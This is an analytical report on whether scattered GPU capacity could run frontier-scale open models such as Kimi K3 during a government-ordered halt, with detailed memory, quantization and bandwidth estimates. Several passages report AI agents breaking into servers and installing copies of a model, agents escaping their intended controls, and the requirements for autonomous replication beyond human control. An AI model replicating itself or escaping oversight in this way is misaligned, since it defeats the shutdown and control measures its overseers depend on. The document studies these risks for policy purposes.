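# Could scattered GPU capacity run frontier-scale AI models during a halt?

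## What would still be running after a halt?

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. This concentration makes it conceivable to impose a halt, an ordered or agreed stop to running and training frontier AI models. Authorities would enforce a halt first at the largest operators, which are the leading AI developers and the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle).

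A halt would leave many accelerators switched on. Some belong to small cloud companies, universities, ordinary firms and people with gaming PCs. Together, this hardware is the long-tail capacity. A frontier-scale model has roughly a trillion parameters or more and is at or near the best capability of its time. Whether the long-tail capacity could run one depends on who has a copy of the model, how much memory the hardware has and how it is connected.

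### How far the order reaches

Suppose the largest operators comply and stop serving their frontier models, while the small owners keep running their GPUs because the order does not name them or because they ignore it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced as H.R. 9917 in July 2026, proposes something close to a halt. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and only systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. It exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A company that only rents out chips also seems to fall outside the bill, since it neither operates the model nor offers it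 to anyone. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so the bill's coverage could widen. But in an interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said the bill as written would not affect models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The companies' own shutdown procedures have a similar limit. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Such procedures can stop what runs on OpenAI's systems, but they wouldn't affect a server in a university basement.

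Some proposals would stop less than this scenario assumes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models. Barnett describes a similar regime, with an exception for the case that matters for long-tail capacity. If a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments would have to monitor inference (running a trained model) even on small clusters, and he thinks that may be prohibitively difficult.

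### What it takes to run a model

A trained language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called parameters or weights. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on two Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The model's files total about 119 GB, so each of its 122 billion parameters takes up roughly one byte, or eight bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published models, it would fill about 244 GB and need four H100s. At four bits, it would take up about 61 GB and fit on one. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization, and it sometimes reduces the model's quality.

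The "A10B" in the name stands for 10 billion active parameters. Qwen3.5 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each token therefore uses only 10 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so all 119 GB must stay loaded.

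*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running models across scattered GPUs, describes two phases in answering a request. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each step needs little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so memory becomes the bottleneck. For a single user of the example model, each new token requires reading about 10 GB of weights to do about 20 billion operations, and the reading takes far longer than the arithmetic.

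The data the chip reads includes the KV (key-value) cache, the model's working record of the text so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation needs its own. On two H100s, the weights leave about 40 GB for caches and everything else.

Serving many requests together, known as batching, uses the hardware much more efficiently because each reading of the weights serves every request. With 200 users at once, their requests might together call on nearly every expert, so a step could read the full 119 GB. But that step would produce 200 tokens, so it would read about 0.6 GB of weights per token instead of 10 GB. One instance, a single complete running copy of the weights, may therefore serve many AI agents at once, until their caches fill the memory. The H100-equivalent, the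 usual unit for adding up mixed hardware, also needs to be used with care, because it counts peak 8-bit operations per second, which often don't limit decode speed.

A model too big for one chip has to be split. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a run of consecutive layers (the successive stages of the network) and passes intermediate results from one machine to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, and expert parallelism spreads the experts across them. Both require the chips to exchange data at every layer. Air and colleagues used tensor parallelism for their pair of H100s, which is routine between chips in the same server but much harder between two houses. A last resort is offloading, which keeps part of the model in ordinary computer memory or on disk, where there is more room but reading is much slower.

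Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Scher and colleagues give about 5 × 10²⁴ operations for the training of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI open-weight model of nearly the same size as the example. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for training, two of them would need about 200 years. Ten thousand would need about two weeks, and they would have to exchange updates throughout, which favors putting them all in one place. Running the finished model doesn't require repeating any of this work. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs needed to train a frontier model with the single cluster of a few GPUs needed to run it. "A few" is imprecise, but the gap is enormous on any reading, and it explains why a halt that reliably stops training might still fail to stop use.

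### Who holds the remaining hardware

The best-equipped part of the long tail is the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 of them worldwide and describes start-ups, research labs and enterprises turning to them when hyperscalers could not supply chips quickly enough. Neoclouds use much the same hardware as hyperscalers. Their servers typically hold eight data-center GPUs, with links between the chips that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and fast networks connect the servers. This makes a neocloud technically the easiest place to run a very large model.

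It is less clear whether neoclouds would escape a halt. The biggest run sites that an inspector could find fairly easily. McKinsey reports that hyperscalers are neoclouds' anchor customers, and that some neoclouds get more than half of their revenue from one or two clients. If those clients stop, the chips they rent might stop too, or sit idle while an indebted owner looks for another renter.

Marketplaces rent out accelerators owned by many third parties, from spare data-center servers to gaming PCs. A customer may well find a good eight-GPU server on one, but several linked by a fast network are harder to find, so the practical unit tends to be a single machine. Some universities and firms with their own equipment have proper clusters, while others have a couple of servers on an ordinary office network, bought for a project that has since ended.

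Home machines are individually the weakest. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100, and a home connection may upload only a few megabytes per second. Air and colleagues cite a rough ceiling of 40 billion parameters for what current consumer cards can run, and the example model is three times that size.

Swarm software is meant to get around the ceiling by letting independently owned machines run one model together over the internet. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes a program that pools GPUs "sitting in offices, in closets, under desks" and splits a large model by layers, with layers 0 to 15 on one machine and 16 to 31 on the next, for example. Its catalog includes mixture-of-experts models of up to 235 billion parameters. The company whose networking library the program uses published her post, which gives no speeds. Tong and colleagues measured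 such a system on seven machines with consumer cards in separate data centers, but the model had only 32 billion parameters. They observe that passing data between machines can take significantly longer than the computation itself.

### Who has the weights

This hardware is useful only to someone who has a model to run on it, and the easiest models to get are those with published weights. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and once thousands of people have downloaded the files, nobody can recall them by order. Lieu's office names Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the open-weight models quickly catching up with the leading American ones.

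The weights of a closed model stay on its developer's servers unless someone steals them or an insider secretly copies them before the halt begins. Developers cannot easily prove that neither has happened. Barnett points out that ordinary training already scatters copies and saved checkpoints across many chips, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which governments shut down and delete every copy of a rogue model after a deadly cyberattack, but it does not explain how anyone would know that they had found the last copy. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

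The third possibility is a model that copies itself. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a server, take its login credentials and install a working copy of a model there. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse. A smaller Qwen model, started with a single prompt, copied itself through three more rented machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The targets were easy, each with one deliberate flaw and no defenses, and the prompt told the agent where to find them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but it installed Qwen and had no access to its own weights. A closed frontier model would also have to obtain its own weights, which may be the hardest step.

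It therefore matters who arranges the computing. The UK's AI Security Institute lists four things an AI agent would need to replicate on its own: its weights, the ability to deploy them on new systems, money or computing to run the copies, and a way to keep its access and avoid coming back under human control. A person who wants to run an open-weight model after a halt can download the weights and pay for most of the rest with a credit card. Air and colleagues paid $5–8 an hour for two H100s.

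A model acting alone has to steal or earn all its GPU capacity while staying hidden. METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI systems, at first expected such agents to struggle to obtain many GPUs without legal standing. It later concluded, by argument rather than observation, that no decisive barrier would stop them from multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confinement, but he still classes full escape as hypothetical. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate known hacking techniques.

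The two cases can also overlap. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on attackers who built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them. Those attackers needed neither weights nor GPUs of their own. The distinction matters less for hardware, because a model needs the same memory whoever starts it. What willing people could run on the long tail is therefore a fair guide to the most that a self-directed model could run there.

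### Four smaller questions

Whether the long tail could run frontier AI depends on three questions. The first is whether the model fits in the memory of machines that small owners have, or can be split between several owners. The second is how fast it would produce text in either case. The third is how many copies the suitable machines could run at once, and how many users each copy could serve.

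The example model fits on two GPUs that anyone can rent, and it runs fast enough to carry out a break-in. Anyone with two such GPUs could have a copy. A frontier-scale model is at least about ten times larger, so these points may not hold for it.

The fourth question is whether the result is enough to matter, which depends on what the model is used for. One slow copy might be enough for a person who wants help with a biological weapon. Automating AI research, the other use that worries Barnett, would probably take a great many copies running quickly for months.

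## How much memory does a frontier-scale model need?

To run a model, a set of machines must hold three things in memory: the weights, the KV caches of the conversations in progress, and some working space for intermediate results and the serving software. In gigabytes:

memory = (parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + KV cache + working space

The weights usually take up by far the most memory in a frontier-scale model, and they are also the hardest part to reduce. An operator can shrink the cache by keeping conversations short or serving fewer users, but all the weights have to be loaded before the model can produce its first token.

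Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2026, is a good example because anyone can measure its files. The model card on Dell's catalog page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Hyperstack, a small cloud company, measured the download at 1.56 terabytes (TB) in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter.

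### Why every expert needs a place

Of K3's 93 layers, 92 contain 896 experts each. For each token, 16 experts are selected in each of those layers. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on speeding up this step, describes an expert as three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The experts across all 92 layers therefore total 2.72 trillion parameters, or 97% of the model. A single token uses only about 49 billion of these. The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that every token passes through.

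There may be few experts that an operator could safely leave on disk, because a text soon uses nearly all of them. If every expert were equally likely to be chosen, 100 tokens would use about 83% of the experts in a layer, and 250 tokens, less than a page of text, would use 99%. Real choices are less even, and a text on one subject may use some experts more than others. But Moonshot AI trained K3 with a method that balances the load among experts, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). (vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models.) With expert parallelism, each GPU holds 112 complete experts from every layer if there are eight GPUs, or 56 if there are sixteen.

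The experts' storage format also accounts for the figure of 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot AI stores them in MXFP4, a four-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares an eight-bit scale. Each expert parameter therefore takes 4.25 bits, and all the experts together take about 1,446 GB. If the remaining 55 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add about 111 GB. The total is within 0.3% of the size that Hyperstack measured.

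### From gigabytes to machines

Dividing 1,561 GB by the memory of one device gives the minimum number of devices needed to hold the weights alone. Yang and Armour list the memory of several desktop and server machines in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs Across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026). The B200 and B300 are Nvidia's newer data-center GPUs.

| Device | Memory | Devices for K3's weights alone | Published setup for one copy of K3 |
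|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 49 | – |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | 17 | – |
| DGX Spark (desktop computer) | 128 GB | 13 | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32, in four servers |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16, in two servers |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8, in one server |

The working setups are larger than the division implies, partly because GPU servers usually come with eight GPUs. vLLM's developers give one server of eight B300s as the minimum for K3. They also support sixteen B200s, and eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators work too. Before the release, the developers could only estimate the size of the files, and vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) put the minimum at 1,680 GB, about 8% more than the weights turned out to need.

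A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of GPU memory, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. That is about 25 GB less than K3's weights, so an owner with one such server would have to find a second and link the two. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB free after loading the weights. vLLM's developers nevertheless write that K3 "can barely fit" in such a server. They may be thinking of a commercial service with many users, who need a lot of cache. One person running a few agents would have memory to spare.

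#### Older hardware

The H200 is a less certain case. vLLM's developers marked a setup of two eight-GPU H200 servers as verified, but a user who tried it at launch could not get it to work. The user reported on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* that vLLM loaded about 130 GB of weights onto each card instead of the expected 98 GB, which left too little space for the cache. Doubling the number of cards barely helped. The same servers did run K3 with SGLang, another serving program, which loaded 102.75 GB of weights onto each card. The failure was a software bug, so two H200 servers are enough. Nvidia's recipe, *Kimi-K3*, uses twice as many, with one copy of the model spread over 32 H200s.

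Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s, which vLLM's developers had not listed for the model. It needed 32 of them, mainly because of how the model had to be divided rather than how much memory it required. Hyperstack used tensor parallelism across all the cards, which splits the model into equal parts. K3 has 96 attention heads (the units that relate each token to earlier ones), and its internal vectors are 7,168 numbers long. The largest number that divides both is 32. The next largest is 16, but using 16 cards would put about 91 GB of weights on each 80 GB card.

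That limit comes from the way Hyperstack split the model. Lambda, a neocloud, used tensor parallelism within each of two servers and pipeline parallelism between them, and Nvidia's H200 recipe does the same across four groups of eight GPUs. With this arrangement, only the eight GPUs within a group have to split each layer evenly, so three H100 servers, with 1,920 GB in total, might be enough for K3.

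Splitting a model over more cards also wastes some memory. An even division would have put about 45 GB of weights on each of Hyperstack's cards, but each held almost 60 GB, according to its log. The H200 user saw a smaller excess on half as many cards. The software probably copies some parts of the model onto every card. A very large number of small cards, such as the 32 GB RTX 5090, would then be even less suitable than the table suggests, because the copied parts would take up a larger share of each card's memory.

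#### Room for conversations

Once the weights fit, the size of the cache limits how much text the model can work with at once. Hyperstack's software set aside 3.62 GB on each card for a cache of 140,352 tokens, while the H200 user had 7.95 GB for 308,608 tokens. Both come to about 26 kilobytes per token on each card, even though one copy ran on 32 cards and the other on 16. Each card must therefore have held the whole cache rather than a share of it.

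At that rate, a conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, would take up about 27 GB on every card. Hyperstack advertises its setup as serving the full million tokens, but the cache recorded in its log had room for only about 140,000. That is not a serious problem for a small user, since 140,000 tokens is around 100,000 words. It matters more when several agents work at once, because they share the cache.

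K3's design already limits how much memory its cache needs. vLLM's developers explain that most of its layers keep a record that stays the same size as the text grows. Only 24 of the 93 layers have a cache that grows with each token. If all 93 did, each token would take up almost four times as much memory.

### Other open models

Kimi K3 is the largest model in the next table. Most of the parameter counts come from *Model Architectures*, an overview of current open models by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from its model card. Entries marked "est." assume 4.5 bits per parameter, as in K3, and leave about a fifth of the machine's memory for everything except the weights. Yang and Armour use the same margin, allowing 512 of the 640 GB on a server with eight H100s for weights.

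| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Smallest published or estimated setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB | eight B300s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,350 GB (est.) | eight B300s (est.) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 893 GB | eight H200s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 594 GB | eight H200s |
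| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 560 GB (est.) | four B200s |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 460 GB (est.) | eight H100s (est.) |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | about 40 billion | 420 GB (est.) | eight H100s (est.) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 240 GB (est.) | four H100s (est.) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB (est.) | one DGX Station |
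| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB (est.) | one RTX 5090 (est.) |

The estimates assume that someone has made a four-bit version of each model. At eight bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max would take up 2,400 GB and no longer fit on eight B300s. GLM-5.2 would take up 744 GB and need a server of H200s instead of H100s.

The file size and setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. The files contain the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026, including a small add-on that speeds up output. The model fits fairly tightly on eight H200s. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* limits conversations on such a server to 86,016 tokens because of insufficient memory, whereas vLLM's allows 800,000. The two setups use different versions of the model and divide it among the GPUs differently, so the software again makes a large difference on identical hardware.

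The four-bit files of Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, take up 594 GB, and the model needs about 640 GB of memory in use, according to Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing center. That is the entire memory of eight H100s, so vLLM's *Kimi-K2.6* recommends eight H200s. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and a quantized version runs on four B200s or B300s, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The memory it needs depends on its total parameters, not its active parameters, which Stanciuc puts at 52 billion and *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) put at 49 billion for the preview.

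Three of the five models with a trillion parameters or more therefore fit in a single older server, or in half of a somewhat newer one. This matters for the long tail, where the practical unit is often one machine. The other two, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, need either a server of the newest generation or several older ones connected by a good network.

At the lower end, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* includes instructions for running that model on the single GPU of a DGX Station, a large desktop computer from Nvidia. A 27-billion-parameter dense model fits on one gaming card at four bits per parameter. "Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every token, so none of the card's memory holds inactive experts.

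### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization is the obvious way to fit a large model into a smaller machine. It used to be able to shrink a model by a factor of four, from 16 bits per weight to 4, but developers of the newest models have often made most of that reduction already. K3's experts come at four bits, and so do those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* notes. Shrinking these models much further requires going below four bits.

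If only the experts shrink and the format of the scales stays the same, K3 would take up about 1,220 GB at three bits and 880 GB at two. The three-bit version would fit on eight B200s and the two-bit version on eight H200s, so either way K3 would need one server instead of two. Even at two bits, it would still be far too big for a home machine, because the weights alone would fill 28 RTX 5090s.

Using fewer bits per weight can also reduce the model's quality. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values, a three-bit number eight and a two-bit number four. The weights in each block share a scale, which reduces the effect, but the rounding still gets coarser with every bit removed.

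Published measurements suggest that models lose little or no quality at eight bits, but the evidence at four bits is weaker. Yang and Armour compared eight-bit weights from the models' own developers with the 16-bit originals and found no measurable change in the average score over seven tests. Nvidia tested its own four-bit conversion of DeepSeek V4 Pro in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026). None of the six scores moved by more than two points, and three went up. However, the original model's experts were already at four bits, although Nvidia labels it "FP8", an eight-bit format. The test therefore compared one four-bit format with another for nearly all of the weights.

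Moonshot AI avoided part of the problem by rounding K3's weights to four bits during all training after the main stage, so the model could adapt to the rounding. A third party who compresses the finished model usually can't do this, since it takes a training run on a very large model. Mistral's previous large model was converted to four bits after training. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* recommends the eight-bit version for texts of more than 64,000 tokens, because the four-bit version did worse on them. It also warns of a small loss on images.

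None of these tests goes below four bits, so they don't measure how good a two-bit K3 would be. Judging by Mistral's model, losses may also be hard to detect in short tests. The sizes at two and three bits are the least memory K3 might need, and it may be less capable at those sizes.

Some owners might accept that risk. One user on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* wonders about running a "slightly quantized" K3 on a workstation with 1 TB of ordinary memory and two 32 GB GPUs, keeping the most-used experts on the GPUs and offloading the rest. But the machine has about 1,060 GB in total, so the experts would have to be quantized to below three bits per weight. A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory could hold K3 as published with very little GPU memory, though it might not run at a useful speed.

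### Closed models

The memory a model needs depends on its parameter count and how many bits it uses per parameter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish neither number for their leading models. A model with five trillion parameters would take up 5 TB at eight bits per parameter, or 2.5 TB at four. Outsiders sometimes guess a model's size from its price or speed, but these also depend on profit margins, hardware and batching.

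A model's size can't be reliably inferred from its capability. On the benchmarks in its model card, K3 was often within a few points of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best closed models available when it came out. So 2.8 trillion parameters were enough to come close to the frontier of July 2026. The closed models could have been several times larger, or smaller and better trained. Training can greatly improve a model without making it much larger, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to vLLM's developers, the August version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a programming test, up from 12.8 for the preview. The model's main structure was the same, and its files had grown by only about 3%.

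If the best closed models are several times larger than K3, they need proportionally more memory. A model three times K3's size, with 8.4 trillion parameters at the same 4.5 bits, would have 4.7 TB of weights. With a fifth of the memory left free, it would need 24 B300s or 48 H200s. At ten times K3's size, the weights would take up 15.6 TB and the model would need about 72 B300s or 144 H200s. Storing the weights at eight bits would roughly double these numbers.

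Many of the small owners couldn't run a model of ten trillion parameters, because it needs several servers with fast links between them. K3 needs only one server, which a person can rent by the hour without anyone else's cooperation. In the long tail, the owners who could run the larger model are mostly neoclouds and the better-equipped universities, and it would still take a modest amount of their hardware. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 GPUs of the B300's generation in a single rack, and one rack could hold a model ten times K3's size.

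## How fast does such a model run on one machine?

Once Kimi K3 fits on a machine, its speed for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their own memory. This is because, when generating text, the chips take far longer to read the model's weights than to do the arithmetic.

In a server with eight B300s, reading the active weights takes a few hundred times as long as the arithmetic. One token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations for K3. Each B300 can do about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so eight of them finish the arithmetic in about 5 microseconds. Reading the weights takes them one to two milliseconds. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of decode limits by Nvidia researchers, calculates that chips serving only a few requests use 1% or less of their main arithmetic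 capacity.

### The bandwidth ceiling

For a single request, if each pass through the model produces one token:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Running K3 as published probably requires reading about 136 GB of weights per token. Of its 104 billion active parameters, the 49 billion in experts take up only 26 GB, but the 55 billion in the shared parts probably add about 110 GB, because they seem to take 16 bits each. The usual shortcut is to multiply all the active parameters by the model's average of 4.5 bits. That gives about 58 GB, which is probably too low because 16-bit parameters make up a larger share of the active parameters than of the whole model. An owner could get down to about 58 GB by compressing the shared parts too, at some risk to quality.

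| Machine | Bandwidth | Ceiling at 136 GB per token | Ceiling at 58 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-socket server with DDR4 memory | 0.41 TB/s | 3 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s |
| Two eight-H200 servers in a pipeline | 38 TB/s | 280 tokens/s | 660 tokens/s |
| One eight-B300 server | 64 TB/s | 470 tokens/s | 1,100 tokens/s |
| One rack of 72 GB200 or GB300 GPUs | 576 TB/s | 4,200 tokens/s | 9,900 tokens/s |

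DDR4 is an older type of ordinary computer memory. A server with two processors has sixteen channels of it, each carrying 25.6 GB/s. The GPU figures use memory bandwidths of 4.8 TB/s for an H200 and 8 TB/s for a B200, from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200. The two H200 servers have a combined bandwidth of 77 TB/s, but in a pipeline only one server works on a given token at a time, so a single user gets the bandwidth of one server.

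Long conversations lower these ceilings, because each new token also requires reading the KV cache. Eight B300s would each read about 17 GB of weights per token. If every card holds the whole cache, as in the deployments that Hyperstack and the H200 user logged, a million-token conversation adds about 27 GB to what each card reads per token. The ceiling then falls from 470 tokens per second to about 180.

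### What servers actually reach

Measured speeds for one user are well below the ceilings. The highest per-user speed in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) is 200 tokens per second. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites a SemiAnalysis test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro ran a single request on B300s at 216 tokens per second. By the shortcut, V4 Pro needs about 27 GB per token, so eight B300s would have a ceiling of about 2,300 tokens per second. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes running a trillion-parameter model on eight B200s, for which the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 3,400.

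Part of the gap comes from the chips waiting for one another. Davies and colleagues model the time for one pass as:

time per pass = the longer of (arithmetic time, reading time) + waiting time

These speed estimates assume that chips sharing a layer must exchange results three times per layer. Each exchange is assumed to take 0.2 microseconds in a small group and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16 chips. For Llama 3 405B, a dense model, the estimated maximum is 86 tokens per second on eight chips and 776 on 128, so the larger group is only nine times as fast with 16 times the bandwidth.

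With the same assumptions, K3's 93 layers would cost a 72-GPU rack about 0.42 milliseconds of waiting per token, while reading 136 GB would take only 0.24 milliseconds. The ceiling drops from 4,200 tokens per second to about 1,500. (The study's own figures for a mixture of experts, DeepSeek V3, are less useful here. Its limit of 52 tokens per second on eight chips is what one gets by reading all 671 billion parameters for each token, which is closer to a busy server than to a single user.)

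The study assumes shorter delays than occur in practice and leaves out software overhead. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the losses from 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips use 30% of their nominal bandwidth, and each pass takes a further fixed 5 milliseconds for communication, scheduling and uneven use of the experts.

If the same losses apply to K3, an eight-B300 server needs about 7 milliseconds per token to read 136 GB and 5 for overhead, so it generates roughly 80 tokens per second. A 72-GPU rack needs less than 1 millisecond for the reading but has the same overhead, so it generates about 170 tokens per second. Nine times the hardware therefore makes the model only about twice as fast for one user. K3 has more layers than K2.5, so its overhead may be larger than 5 milliseconds.

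The measured 200 tokens per second is above that estimate, probably because of speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Bandwidth still limits the number of passes per second, but a pass can produce several tokens when the predictions are correct. Epoch AI estimates that this speeds up decoding about threefold. The gain may be smaller when a mixture-of-experts model serves a single user, because the predicted tokens use different experts and the server has to read those as well.

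Software can also keep good hardware from running at full speed. Lambda ran K3 on two eight-B200 servers with 32 requests at once and got 298 output tokens per second in total, or 9.3 per user, which is about as fast as most people read. Those 32 requests should use about 44% of the experts, so a pass would read roughly 740 GB, which takes about 12 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The average gap between tokens was 103 milliseconds. Lambda used a pre-release build of vLLM and had to switch off some of its faster communication routines to stop the servers from freezing. New prompts of 8,192 tokens probably also interrupted answers already in progress, since one gap in a hundred lasted more than 1.35 seconds.

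### Links between the chips

Eight GPUs can combine their bandwidth only if they all work on the same layer at once, as they do with tensor parallelism. Each GPU reads only its own slice of the layer, and they have to add up their partial results before any of them can start the next step.

Each token requires exchanging little data. One of K3's internal vectors takes up about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so three exchanges in each of 93 layers, or 279 in all, move about 4 megabytes. The delay of each exchange therefore matters more than the capacity of the link. At 1.5 microseconds each, the exchanges add 0.4 milliseconds per token. At 50 microseconds, a plausible figure for an ordinary local network, they add 14 milliseconds, which a patient user could tolerate.

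The tokens of a long prompt, however, all go through the model together, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires the GPUs to exchange at least 40 GB.

| Link | Where it is used | Speed in each direction | Time for 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 | B200 and B300 servers, GB200 and GB300 racks | 900 GB/s | 0.04 seconds |
| NVLink 4 | H100 and H200 servers | 450 GB/s | 0.09 seconds |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | newer cards in ordinary slots | 64 GB/s | 0.6 seconds |
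| 400-gigabit Ethernet or InfiniBand | between data-center servers | 50 GB/s | 0.8 seconds |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | older cards in ordinary slots | 32 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | better office networks | 1.25 GB/s | 32 seconds |
| 1-gigabit Ethernet | most offices and homes | 0.125 GB/s | over 5 minutes |

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. PCIe is the standard slot for cards in a PC or server. Recent gaming cards lack NVLink, so those in the same machine communicate over PCIe.

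Pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic. The same 10,000-token prompt crosses each boundary between machines only once, as about 143 megabytes of data. This is why Lambda linked its two servers in a pipeline. But as Davies and colleagues point out, a pipeline doesn't shorten the wait for an individual user. It makes room for a larger model and lets the machines process several requests at once, each at a different stage.

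With expert parallelism, the router (the part of the model that picks the experts) sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its 16 experts. With one user and eight GPUs, each GPU runs an average of two of the 16, but the busiest often runs four or more, and the others have to wait for it to finish. In a 72-GPU rack, a single token can keep at most 16 GPUs busy with experts. Expert parallelism only works well with enough users to spread the work evenly.

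### Many users at once

A mixture of experts gains less than a dense model from the first few users in a batch, because each new user also needs some experts that the others don't. The following estimates for K3 on eight B300s use Epoch AI's two losses but exclude speculative decoding and the time to read the caches. They assume that every expert is used equally often.

| Users | Experts read per pass | Data read per pass | Speed per user | Total output |
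|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 136 GB | 83 tokens/s | 83 tokens/s |
| 8 | 13% | 300 GB | 48 tokens/s | 380 tokens/s |
| 32 | 44% | 740 GB | 23 tokens/s | 730 tokens/s |
| 128 | 90% | 1,410 GB | 13 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 12 tokens/s | 3,000 tokens/s |

Increasing the number of users from 1 to 32 multiplies total output by nine, but each user's speed falls by almost three-quarters. Increasing it from 128 to 256 nearly doubles total output and barely slows each user, because the server already reads nearly all the experts at 128. Beyond 256, the caches become the constraint, for both memory and bandwidth.

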